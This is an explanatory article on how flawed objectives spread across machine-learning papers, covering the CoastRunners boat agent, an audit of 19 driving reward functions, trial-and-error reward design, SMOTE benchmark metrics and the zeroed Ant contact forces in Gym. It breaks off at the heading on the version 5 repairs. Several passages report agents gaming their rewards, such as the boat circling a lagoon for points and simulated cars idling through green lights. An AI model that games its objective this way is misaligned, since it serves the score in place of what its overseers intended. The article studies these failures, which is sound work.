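# Why flawed objectives survive peer review and get reused across papers

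## What an objective is and how papers come to share one

In machine learning, an objective is what researchers train a system to maximise, or what they use to score it. It can be a rule that awards points to a simulated robot, a formula for error, an answer key, or a set of tests that code has to pass. Researchers often reuse an objective that someone else wrote, because they can only compare two methods on the same task with the same scoring. They also reuse any errors it contains, and some of these errors have passed peer review and stayed in use across papers for years.

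### Reward, return and policy

Many of the clearest cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program called the agent acts inside another program, the environment, which might simulate a robot, a road or a game. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then computes what happens next and returns a new observation and a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The agent turns observations into actions using a rule called its policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

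*MLREF* (2026), a paper on designing rewards with the help of language models, gives the quantity to maximise as

J(π; R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy and R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t. The factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the randomness in a run. Only R contains information about the task. *MLREF* concludes that the choice of reward function entirely determines what the agent learns. This is slightly too strong, because the layout of the environment also matters.

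The obvious reward is one point for success and nothing otherwise. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that agents struggle to learn from such a sparse signal, so experts often replace it with a denser one found by ad hoc trial and error. NetHack, a dungeon game used as a research testbed, is an extreme case. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, reports that victory in NetHack is so rare that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing, so researchers commonly train on the game's running score instead. Adding rewards for behaviour that seems helpful along the way is called reward shaping. Any such substitute is a guess about what leads to success.

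OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known wrong guess, which involved a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players understand that the goal is to finish the race, preferably first. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for getting round the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with a finished race, so it put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

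There is no bug here in the usual sense. The game's makers wrote the scoring for people, who already know what a race is. Nor did OpenAI write it: using the in-game score as the reward was the standard convention, as Dharna and colleagues note. So CoastRunners, which usually gets told as a story about a wayward agent, is also a story about an imported objective. The reward rule alone would not have given the problem away, either. Dharna and colleagues think that with slightly different target positions, or without the lagoon, the boat would probably not have ended up going in circles. (They also call CoastRunners an Atari game, which is a slip. OpenAI was training on it with Universe, its own software for running agents.)

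### Losses, metrics, answer keys and tests

Outside reinforcement learning, losses and metrics play the same role. A loss is a formula for how far a model's output is from the desired one, and training lowers its value. A metric is a number researchers use to judge the result. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. For example, in GSM8K the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% use exact matching for at least part of the score, and on those items a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key has an error.

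Answer keys and tests now also serve as rewards in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and running the model's code against a fixed suite of tests on programming problems. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, report on a model from the company Prime Intellect and use the same scoring code for training and evaluation. In its documentation, Prime Intellect calls the two "basically the same thing". This makes errors more harmful, because a wrong entry in an answer key that once only lowered a model's test score by one point now also pushes the model towards the wrong answer during training.

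The grader, which some sources call a verifier, decides whether an output is correct. A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects.

### Routes from one paper to the next

The easiest way to reuse an objective is to type its name. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a widely used library whose registry identifies each environment by a namespace, a name and a version number. One line of code loads the simulated world, the rules for ending an episode and the reward function, so a researcher who only wants to test a new algorithm has little reason to read the reward function. By convention, maintainers raise the version number whenever a change alters an environment's behaviour. This works as long as they notice that the behaviour has changed and authors report the number.

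Language-model training now works the same way. Prime Intellect's training program loads environments by name from a public hub, and its code doesn't have to change to use a new one. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reports that outside contributors supplied more than 400 environments and evaluations in two months, through bounties and a residency scheme.

Forking means copying a whole codebase and then altering the copy. Gymnasium, for example, began as a fork of Gym, the library that OpenAI presented in a 2016 design paper. Senghaas and colleagues complain that many training frameworks keep their environments in subfolders of the training code. Anyone who copies the trainer therefore gets the reward functions as well. A later fix to the original reaches the copies only if someone carries it over.

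A paper can also cite an existing scoring package and use it to grade answers. For INTELLECT-3's mathematics training, Senghaas and colleagues merged 21,200 problems from four earlier collections and graded the answers with a package called math-verify. They found that rule-based grading rejected a non-negligible fraction of right answers, so they had a second model re-examine everything the package marked wrong. This check can recover right answers that the package rejected, but it can't catch wrong answers that the package accepted, because the second model never sees them. Reusing older data is common, and 42.6% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed include data from existing benchmarks.

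Finally, authors copy numbers. A new method needs a baseline, an earlier method to beat, and the easiest way to get a baseline score is to take it from another paper's table. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) audited 76 papers around SMOTE, a technique for classification problems in which one class is rare. SMOTE creates extra examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. In the paper on a method called EMDO, six columns of results match those of an earlier paper by a different group, value for value, on all nine shared datasets. The EMDO paper mentions that the datasets are the same but not that the baseline results are copies. Copying saves computation and is fair when declared, but the new comparison then depends on every choice behind the old score. Copying also spreads mistakes. Two of the audited papers print a class ratio of 1.17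 for a dataset called vehicle, a value that no definition yields from the dataset's class counts.

Rerunning a baseline can produce a worse score than the method has already achieved elsewhere. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed contain at least one result significantly worse than one another paper had already published for the same method. Poor tuning of the older method is one likely cause. The rate was lower on a benchmark whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, where the best known score is easy to look up.

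### Three kinds of error

Imagine a benchmark in which a simulated robot has to deliver parcels.

An objective has a *design flaw* if, as written, it ranks worse behaviour above better. For example, if a delivery robot earns a point whenever it lifts a parcel, a robot that picks up and drops the same parcel all day outscores one that makes deliveries.

An *implementation flaw* is code that computes something other than the objective as described. For example, the described objective may award one point per delivery, but the code resets the counter too early and so misses the last delivery of each run.

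*Version drift* means that the objective changes while its name stays the same. For example, the maintainers raise the penalty for a dropped parcel from one point to ten, and the next year's paper puts its scores in a table beside scores calculated under the old penalty.

CoastRunners is an example of a design flaw. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) lists several implementation flaws from shared libraries, none of which raised an error message. One version of the library Tianshou dropped the rewards that an agent earned while its opponent was moving. RLlib, another library, gave some agents a reward of zero instead of the one the environment had issued.

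The SMOTE audit found many cases of something close to version drift. Of the 192 datasets whose size is stated in two or more papers, 90 have conflicting sizes. The dataset "thyroid", for example, has 7,200 instances in five papers and 720 in four. Some of these differences come from subsamples that the authors declared, but readers can't identify those from the dataset name alone. Measures drift too, and in 14 of 71 studies, Intharah and colleagues found at least one measure whose definition changed its meaning or was impossible to recover. Two of those studies report balanced accuracy as AUC, which is a different measure.

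The boundaries between the three are blurry. *muPRL* (2024), a taxonomy of real faults in reinforcement-learning programs, includes an entry for reward functions that fail to cover everything the agent might do. Whether such a gap belongs to the design or the code depends on what was written down. If a paper never states the full reward, readers can't check the code against it.

### Why a wrong objective raises no alarm

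Many programming mistakes make a program crash, but a program with a wrong objective still runs. Its score rises because raising it is all training does, so the plotted curve looks like progress.

Gou and Lu tested how well such a curve reveals faults. On four simulated control tasks, they corrupted the traffic between the environment and the training program by zeroing rewards, sending stale observations, and reporting false episode endings. With up to a tenth of the values wrong, a check on whether the return had risen enough caught at most one run in ten. A comparison with ten fault-free runs caught at most 21% unless every value was wrong. On Pendulum, the best possible return is zero, so when every reward was zeroed, the log showed a perfect score. On a clean copy of the task, the same policies scored between −1196 and −1639. The check on improvement did flag those runs because the return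 never rose, but someone reading only the final return would have had no warning.

Most of the undetected faults did little damage. Of 728 runs that passed both checks, 723 produced policies no worse than normal variation between fault-free runs would explain. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that learning curves are poor at detecting faults, but it gives little evidence that hidden faults ruin results. Gou and Lu also propose keeping a ledger of every step on each side of the boundary, which caught every corrupted value wherever they used it. But a ledger cannot detect errors inside the environment, where the reward function is normally located. A badly designed reward would cross the boundary unchanged, so the two ledgers would match.

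Comparing methods does little to expose a flawed measure, because the same measure scores all of them. The ranking still comes out orderly, and other laboratories can reproduce it. G-mean, the favourite measure in the SMOTE literature, combines the share of rare cases that a classifier catches with the share of common cases it gets right. Any method that makes a classifier predict the rare class more readily tends to raise G-mean, even if the classifier is no better at telling the two classes apart. In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark of 636 pairings of dataset and learning algorithm, SMOTE beat doing nothing in 83.5% of pairings by G-mean, but in 49.7% by ROC-AUC, which measures how well the classifier separates the classes, and in 34.3% by PR-AUC, which takes precision into account.

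G-mean is a sound formula but a poor way to test whether a new method has improved anything beyond the threshold. Yet it is the most common measure, reported in 41 of the 71 studies, and the reason they give is mostly that it is popular. Of 69 studies that propose a method, 68 found their own to be the best. Fewer than one study in ten uses PR-AUC, although a paper with more than 5,000 citations recommends it for this kind of data. Intharah and colleagues think practices spread when a tool makes them easy and reviewers come to expect them. An author who switches to a better measure also gives up easy comparison with earlier work.

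Dharna and colleagues write that experienced developers expect most reward functions to contain loopholes, and that a new objective deserves distrust even after extensive testing. An old objective deserves distrust too, even if a hundred papers have used it, because those papers tested their methods and mostly took the objective as given.

A flawed objective raises five questions: what was wrong, how it spread, how long it lasted, who found it, and whether correcting it changed any conclusion. In CoastRunners, the score rewarded hitting targets instead of racing. The flawed score spread as far as OpenAI's internal benchmark, but OpenAI does not say how long it lasted. The company's own researchers found the problem when they trained an agent and saw what the boat did, and their post mentions no published result that had to change. The researchers could watch the boat, but a reader of a paper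 usually has only the score, which in this case was 20 percent better than a human's.

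## Autonomous driving: an audit of 19 published reward functions

Unlike CoastRunners, driving has no built-in score, so researchers who train simulated cars have to write their own reward functions, usually by adding up terms for speed, collisions, lane-keeping and other factors. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023; first version posted April 2021) examines whether the reward functions in 19 papers rank good driving above bad. Most of the ones Knox and colleagues could calculate rank a car that crashes above a car that stays parked.

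Thirteen of the 19 papers come from top robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and they are all the papers on reinforcement learning for driving that the team could find there when it began. The other six come from respected autonomous driving venues. The sample is therefore close to a census of the best-reviewed work of the time, and its faults can't be explained by a choice of obscure journals.

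Knox and colleagues then picked ten of the 19, arbitrarily by their own account, and tried to establish each task's exact reward function, discount factor, time step length, and conditions for ending an episode. Only one paper reported all of this, which is also a problem for reviewers, so the team wrote to the authors for the rest. Sometimes the authors weren't sure either. The first author on the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, could only say which discount factor the experiments had probably used. A highway-driving paper's first author did not know how long a time step lasted in simulated seconds.

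### The eight checks

Most of the checks need only the reward function and some arithmetic. A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a fault, while failing one of the last three is a warning. The denominators vary because some checks need details that only the close study supplied.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for outcomes, with no good argument that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers use shaping; 2 more arguably do |
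| 2. Preference order | People agree that one drive is better than another, and the reward function ranks them the other way round | 7 of 9 fail |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward function accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 fail |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward pays for | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 fail |
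| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 author teams who described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task's definition | 9 of 10 fail |

Most of the shaping terms reward behaviour that is usually sensible, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Known methods for adding shaping terms guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Eight of the ten focus papers use shaping, but none of them separates the shaping terms from the real reward or mentions such a guarantee. Two of the eight acknowledge that they shape the reward, and only one of those,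 on a racing game, discusses a drawback. Its cars stick to the middle of the track, where the reward is highest, even when a better line is available. This is the only loophole that the audit found.

Some of these results rest on judgement. As Knox and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to tell a hint from a real goal when nobody has written down the real goal. The 10 of 10 result for missing attributes deserves little weight, because it relies on their own list of eight things that a driving reward should cover. The list includes fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience, and ignoring tyre wear is a minor flaw in a reward function.

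### A crash halfway or a car left parked

The second check relies much less on judgement. Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives without trouble until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten focus papers (in the tenth, a collision appears to be impossible), and in seven of those nine, the crash gets the higher return.

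The reward function in the CARLA paper is a good example. At each step it pays

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Here Δd is the progress along the route in metres, Δv is the gain in speed in km/h, and Δc is the new collision damage, which Knox and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car is on the pavement and in the opposite lane. Suppose a car crashes at 60 km/h halfway along a one-kilometre route, is a total wreck, and ends up entirely in the opposite lane. It earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for the lane and 0.00002 for the damage, which leaves about 501. A parked car gets 0 and a completed drive gets 1,003. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Even a car that crashed after ten metres would score higher than the parked one.

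A time penalty can have a similar effect. The reward function in a 2019 paper on driving through a roundabout subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, to hurry the car along, and 10 points for a collision, so waiting ten seconds loses as many points as crashing. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how, with a progress term like this, a car stuck behind an obstacle may score better by driving into it than by waiting.

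Under the CARLA reward, a completed drive earns twice as much as a crash halfway, so the best policy still avoids any crash it can avoid without losing reward elsewhere. The fault matters when safety requires a delay, for example when the car should slow down before a blind corner or not set out at all in a storm, because the crash penalty is far too small to justify the delay. How often this happened in the published experiments is unknown, since Knox and colleagues did not retrain any of the cars with a corrected reward. They showed that the functions rank drives wrongly, but not how many simulated crashes this caused.

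### How many crashes a reward function accepts

Two reward functions passed the parking test. One comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and the other from a paper on intersections where the car's view is blocked. The third check asks how much risk they accept. It uses a standard idea from utility theory. If a person prefers winning a gamble to not gambling, and not gambling to losing, then there must be some chance of winning at which the person doesn't care whether to gamble. For a driving reward the gamble is to set out, and the safe option is to stay parked. Writing G for the return of a drive and p for the chance of a successful one, the indifference point is where

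G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Take an invented reward function that pays 10 points per kilometre, deducts 350 for a crash, and pays nothing for standing still. On a 10 km route a successful drive returns 100. A crash at the halfway mark returns 50 − 350 = −300, and the parked car gets 0. So

0 = 100p − 300(1 − p), which gives p = 0.75

At this point there are three successful drives for every crash. The three successes cover 30 km and the failed drive covers 5, so the car crashes once every 35 km. In general,

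km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

where the 0.5 stands for the half route that the car covers before it crashes. Any car that does better than one crash in 35 km is, by this reward function, better on the road than in the garage. If the designer wanted 100,000 km between crashes, the penalty would have to go up from 350 points to a million. (In this simple case the distance is just the penalty divided by the pay per kilometre.)

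Knox and colleagues get 0.11 km per crash for the intersection paper and 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive. Their article mistakenly prints a return of −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The formula gives about −2,342, which leads to the published 1.02 km.

For comparison with these distances, the team estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of how much driving drunk raises the risk. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would still be acceptable under the LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine.

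The comparison is a bit unfair, because both tasks consist of a single junction or bend, 20 to 40 metres long, where one would expect crashes, while the human figures average over all kinds of road. But even if the teenager crashed only at junctions, this would close the gap for LeTS-Drive only if junctions were about 80 km apart.

### Tuning until the car behaves

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward functions. All eight started with a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at the result, and changed the weights or terms until the agent learned to drive acceptably.

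The audit found no car driving in circles. Knox and colleagues think trial and error probably catches such loopholes, because a designer who sees this behavior will change the reward. A collision penalty that is too small is much harder to notice. A half-trained car crashes often whatever the penalty is, so the designer takes the crashes as a sign that it needs more training. Once the car usually reaches its destination, the designer stops tuning. It would take a very long time to tell by watching whether a reward function tolerates one crash in 35 km or one in 100,000 km. A penalty that is too large is obvious at once, because the car doesn't move. Tuning by eye therefore tends to push the penalty down.

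Only three of the eight focus papers with shaping report the return, which makes the fault even harder to find. Most compare their trained cars on other measures, such as how often they arrive. These measures are sensible, and often better than the return, but on their own they don't show whether a failure comes from the reward function or the learning. Suppose a fifth of a paper's test drives end in a crash. The agent may be bad at collecting reward, or it may be good at it under a reward function that penalizes crashes too little. A high return would point to the reward function, and a low one to the learning. Without the return, readers will probably blame the learning algorithm, since that is what the paper is about.

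Knox and colleagues also suspected that tuning a reward function with one algorithm would give that algorithm an unfair advantage. Booth, Knox and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the audit, tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They first surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function, so the habit isn't limited to people who work on autonomous driving.

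Booth and colleagues ran their experiments on a toy problem called Hungry Thirsty, which is small enough to test thousands of reward functions. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step there is a 10% chance that it becomes thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this problem is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained ten agents with each of 5,196 such functions, then repeated this with different settings of the learning algorithm.

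The reward functions that did best changed with the settings, which suggests that none was simply better than the rest. The rank correlation between settings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward function's true score, averaged over all of training, was between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 with a factor of 0.99. Changing the algorithm itself had much the same effect. Across 107 hand-written reward functions, the rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms and 0.25 for the sixth.

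Those people were 30 volunteers from American research universities, 17 of them PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to pick a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a small bonus for the best results. All but one shaped the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain score. Sixteen of the 30 handed in a reward function whose best policy fails the task in at least one layout of the grid. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had dropped a reward function that did much better than their final choice when the researchers ran both with a standard algorithm.

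One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, and −1 to being both, which they considered the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at each step. Most of the volunteers (83%) reasoned like this participant, judging how good each situation was on its own. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over an episode.

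The driving rewards seem to come from the same habit. CIRL, a 2018 driving system and one of the seven failures, deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian but awards 60 points ten times a second for driving at 60 km/h. At that speed, the car makes up the penalty in less than a fifth of a second.

Hungry Thirsty is a single toy problem, and many of the volunteers were students in a hurry, so the 68% and the 16 of 30 are poor estimates of how often professional researchers make mistakes with reward functions. Still, the results show that people with training in the subject can misjudge even four numbers on a tiny grid, and a driving reward has many more parts.

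### Objections to the audit

A million-point penalty for crashing might stop a car from ever learning to drive. Early in training the car crashes almost every time it moves, so it soon learns to stay still and never gets any practice. *DriveMind* (2025) compares a new driving system with older ones and reports that one of these, whose only reward is a collision penalty, tends to produce cars that hardly move. That case is extreme because the system gets no reward for progress, but another older system, which combined large safety penalties with other reward terms, often drove too cautiously.

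Knox and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or adding shaping openly and carefully. They also point out that the penalty size that helps learning depends on how well the car currently drives, so no fixed number can be right throughout training. They propose writing down the true reward with a realistic penalty and keeping it fixed as the definition of the task. Training would begin with a much smaller penalty, which would rise step by step to the true value. By the end the shaping is gone, so the best policy is the one that the true reward defines.

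The argument is sound but untested, and the audit lists a practical demonstration as future work. Someone who wrote one of the 19 papers could therefore reply that a correct reward might have been impossible to learn from at the time, or that the published function was only a training aid. In the second case, the paper should have stated the real objective separately, and none of the eight focus papers with reward shaping did.

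One of the seven failures comes from the racing game, where a crash hurts no one. Knox and colleagues mark it on their chart and say that real-world safety standards don't apply to it. Leaving it out changes the result from seven of nine to six of eight.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* also counts a point earned late in the drive as much as one earned early, although nearly all the papers it audits used a discount factor in training. Its justification is that discounting is usually an aid to learning and not part of the task, at least for tasks with a natural end. Discounting would not remove the seven failures anyway. In each of them, the moving car earns more than the parked one until it crashes, and the penalty comes last, so discounting shrinks the penalty more than the earnings before it. With the usual factor of 0.99, an event 300 steps ahead counts for about 5% of its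 full value. If anything, discounting is a further problem, and Knox's later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, lists it as a separate way for a reward to go wrong.

Finally, the team had to guess some route lengths and speeds, and it gave the positive terms their best plausible values, which raises the score for the first half of the drive that ends in a crash. The gaps between scores are too wide for these choices to change the results. Halving the route in the CARLA example still leaves the crash with about 251 points against 0. The article includes every calculation so that readers can try other numbers.

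### Driving rewards since the audit

Five of the ten focus papers ran their experiments in CARLA, and no two of them used the same reward function. The method that spread among them was to choose several things that matter, add them up, and adjust the weights until the car drives. There are some signs of more direct copying. Abouelazm and colleagues cite only two of the papers they reviewed for rewarding acceleration, and the same two for basing the collision penalty on damage. One is the original CARLA paper. The other is *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palanisamy, 2019), which released an open platform for training several vehicles at once. The match suggests that the terms were copied from one paper to the other, but doesn't prove it.

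Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that most driving papers published after the audit still used a plain sum of reward terms, and others a sum with hand-set weights. A common collision term gives the same penalty for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They looked for methods of validating a reward function and found only Knox's eight checks, which they consider hard to apply because nobody can work through every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving. That objection is fair for the search for loopholes, but not for the parking test, which takes a few lines of arithmetic.

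A year later, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered about 100 papers that use CARLA. Among the most common reward terms were collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre, which is one of the audit's standard examples of shaping. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) treats the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues as confirmation of Knox's findings. The 2024 review does confirm that researchers still add all the reward terms together, but it calculated no returns, so it has no later figure to compare with the audit's seven of nine.

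Some researchers now let language models write the reward function. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), a code-writing agent generates the reward terms, aiming for a reward function whose trained policy gets the highest mark on a separate fitness score. This automates trial and error, and the result is only as good as the fitness score. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds that rewards written by language models still reduce all the goals to one number. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) suggests a different check, looking at what a trained car attends to. It compares cars that differ only in their reward function, and one gave the planned route twice as much attention as another.

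*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt at a repair. It starts from Roach, a popular system for driving in CARLA, whose reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading. One of the audit's ten papers has a reward of the same type. Hand-written rules set the desired values at each moment, and an appendix to the Roach paper had already noted that these rules sometimes give a higher reward to a worse situation. At a red light, for example, the desired speed is zero, so a car that stands still gets the full reward for speed. Because red phases in CARLA are long and green ones short, Jaeger and colleagues found that some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this with more training, but they still slowed down when approaching a green light.

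Their replacement rewards only the share of the route completed, up to 100 points. Breaking a minor rule reduces the reward while the violation lasts, and a collision ends the episode. Jaeger and colleagues measured success by the benchmark's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. With the usual amount of data per training update, Roach's reward led to a score of 34 and the new one to 21. With four times as much data per update, the score fell to 2 with Roach's reward and rose to 38 with the new one. With far more training, the new reward led to a score of 64. Earlier work had suggested that such a simple reward gives a car too little to learn from, but this case for complicated rewards depended on a setting of the learning algorithm, much as Booth and colleagues found on their grid.

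The new reward removes the gain from waiting at green lights, but it fails the parking test. A collision subtracts one point and ends the episode, so a car that crashes halfway has about 49 points and a parked car has none. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty this small because, early in training, a larger one could punish the car for starting to drive at all. They also designed the reward to agree closely with the benchmark's driving score, which has the same fault. A parked car scores zero, and a car that crashes halfway scores more than zero unless the deduction for the crash wipes out the whole score.

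## Simulated robots: the MuJoCo locomotion tasks

Researchers who train simulated walking robots have shared the same few reward functions since 2016, whereas those who train simulated cars mostly write their own. The best-known tasks are Ant (four legs), Humanoid, Hopper (one leg) and Walker2d (two legs). In each, the robot has to move forward without falling over. The MuJoCo physics engine calculates how the bodies move, and OpenAI's Gym library supplied everything else, including the rewards. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor Gymnasium, estimates that hundreds or even thousands of papers have used the MuJoCo tasks.

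Gym's developers expected their tasks to change. Because results from before and after a change can't be compared, *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) guaranteed that any environment that changed would get a higher version number. For example, if the pole-balancing task Cartpole-v0 changed, it would become Cartpole-v1.

At first the MuJoCo tasks followed this rule. Version 1 came soon after the 2016 release, corrected several configuration errors and raised the episode length to 1,000 steps. Version 2, in 2018, switched to a newer link between Gym and the simulator, mujoco-py 1.50 or later. Version 3, the same year, let users adjust parts of the reward. But the version number covered only Gym's own code, and the reward also depends on numbers from MuJoCo. Because version 2 allowed mujoco-py 1.50 "or later", it did not specify which version of MuJoCo would supply those numbers.

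### The contact cost in Ant's reward

Ant is a robot 75 cm tall with eight motorised joints. With the default weights, the formula in Farama Foundation's *Ant* comes to

r = h + v − 0.5 Σ aᵢ² − 0.0005 Σ fⱼ²

Here h is 1 while the robot is "healthy", meaning its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres above the ground, and v is its forward speed in metres per second. The aᵢ are the eight torques that the agent applies to the joints, each between −1 and 1. The fⱼ are contact forces, the outside pushes and twists on the robot's body parts, mostly from the ground. The 13 body parts have six numbers each, 78 in total, and the environment clips each number to between −1 and 1 before squaring it.

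The last term, the contact cost, is small. If all 78 numbers are at their limit, it is 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 points per step, or 39 points over 1,000 steps. The torque cost can be a hundred times higher. An ant that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1,000 points, and EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of a library that reimplements the tasks, gives 6,000 as Ant's reward threshold. The contact cost over an episode is therefore at most 0.65% of that threshold.

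The contact forces were also part of the agent's observation in versions 2 and 3. Of the observation's 111 numbers, 27 described the robot's position and movement and 84 were contact forces (the 78 above and six for the ground, which are always zero).

### Zero forces under the same name

MuJoCo 2.0 stopped calculating contact forces unless the robot model contained force sensors or a program triggered the calculation. Ant and Humanoid had no such sensors and Gym didn't trigger the calculation, so both tasks received zeros. This removed the contact cost from the reward and left three quarters of Ant's observation at zero. No error message appeared, and the names of the tasks stayed the same. Hopper and Walker2d were unaffected because they don't use contact forces.

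On 20 June 2019, pratikac reported to Gym's developers in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 numbers, which represent contact forces, were always zero, even when the ant touched the ground. In the replies, AlexanderGri quoted the relevant line from MuJoCo's changelog and asked whether the rewards were meant to differ between simulator versions. Another user called it a severe bug that could invalidate comparisons with published papers.

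The maintainer christopherhesse thanked them and suggested staying on the old simulator. AlexanderGri objected that Gym would then miss new features, such as simulating deformable objects, and proposed two ways to fix the tasks on the new one: adding force sensors to the robot models or calling the missing function directly. In November 2019 christopherhesse settled on the old simulator, since the tasks "don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway". From then on, Gym's standard installation specified the older version, but users could override this, and Ant-v2 would still run on MuJoCo 2.0 without an error or warning.

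The question came up again in *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, issue 1636 on Gym's bug tracker. A maintainer closed it in favour of an older issue, which the person asking had already read and found to be about something else. Another user, anyboby, objected that contact forces are part of the reward and shouldn't depend on the installed simulator version. Others agreed, and anyboby offered a workaround but could not guarantee that it reproduced the old rewards exactly.

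The third report, *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022), is from 4 February 2022. JamesKCS ran ten million steps with random actions, and every contact force was zero. JamesKCS also pointed out that the earlier fix no longer made sense because the installation instructions now specified MuJoCo 2.1.0. With another user's help, JamesKCS then installed MuJoCo 1.5 and ran a million steps, and the contact forces were no longer zero.

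In that run's output, only 54 of the 84 numbers were ever nonzero. The other 30 belong to the ground and to the uppermost part of each leg, which apparently never touched anything. If this also holds for trained ants, the contact cost can't exceed 27 points per episode, and the figure of 39 points given above is too high.

### Version 4 and a comparison of two rewards

Gym's developers built version 4 later in 2022, when they moved the tasks to MuJoCo's own Python interface. They got Ant's contact forces working again but switched them off by default, because Ant had scored lower in training with them. Gym's documentation presented this as a general finding that training with contact forces "can perform worse".

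The comparison was unfair because the setting that lets the agent observe contact forces also puts the contact cost back into the reward. If two ants had moved identically, the one with contact forces would have scored lower. The user Kallinteris-Andreas noticed this, and Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* preserves the report and two of the replies. On 15 December 2022 the maintainer rodrigodelazcano conceded that the original justification "is wrong, sorry about that" and promised to run a proper comparison that weekend.

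This doesn't prove the forces are harmless. The subtraction can explain a gap of at most 39 points per episode. If the ants with contact forces scored hundreds of points lower, something else must have contributed, perhaps the 84 extra inputs.

Neither rodrigodelazcano nor a second maintainer, pseudo-rnd-thoughts, thought the mistake called for a version 5, and they preferred to add a note to the documentation. But the documentation had other problems. Gym's page for *Ant* includes the contact cost in the reward formula, although Ant-v4 didn't subtract it by default, and gives the size of the observation as 27 numbers at the top and 111 further down. A researcher who ran Ant-v4 with its default settings and copied the formula into a paper would have described a reward that the experiments did not use.

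### The version 5 repairs

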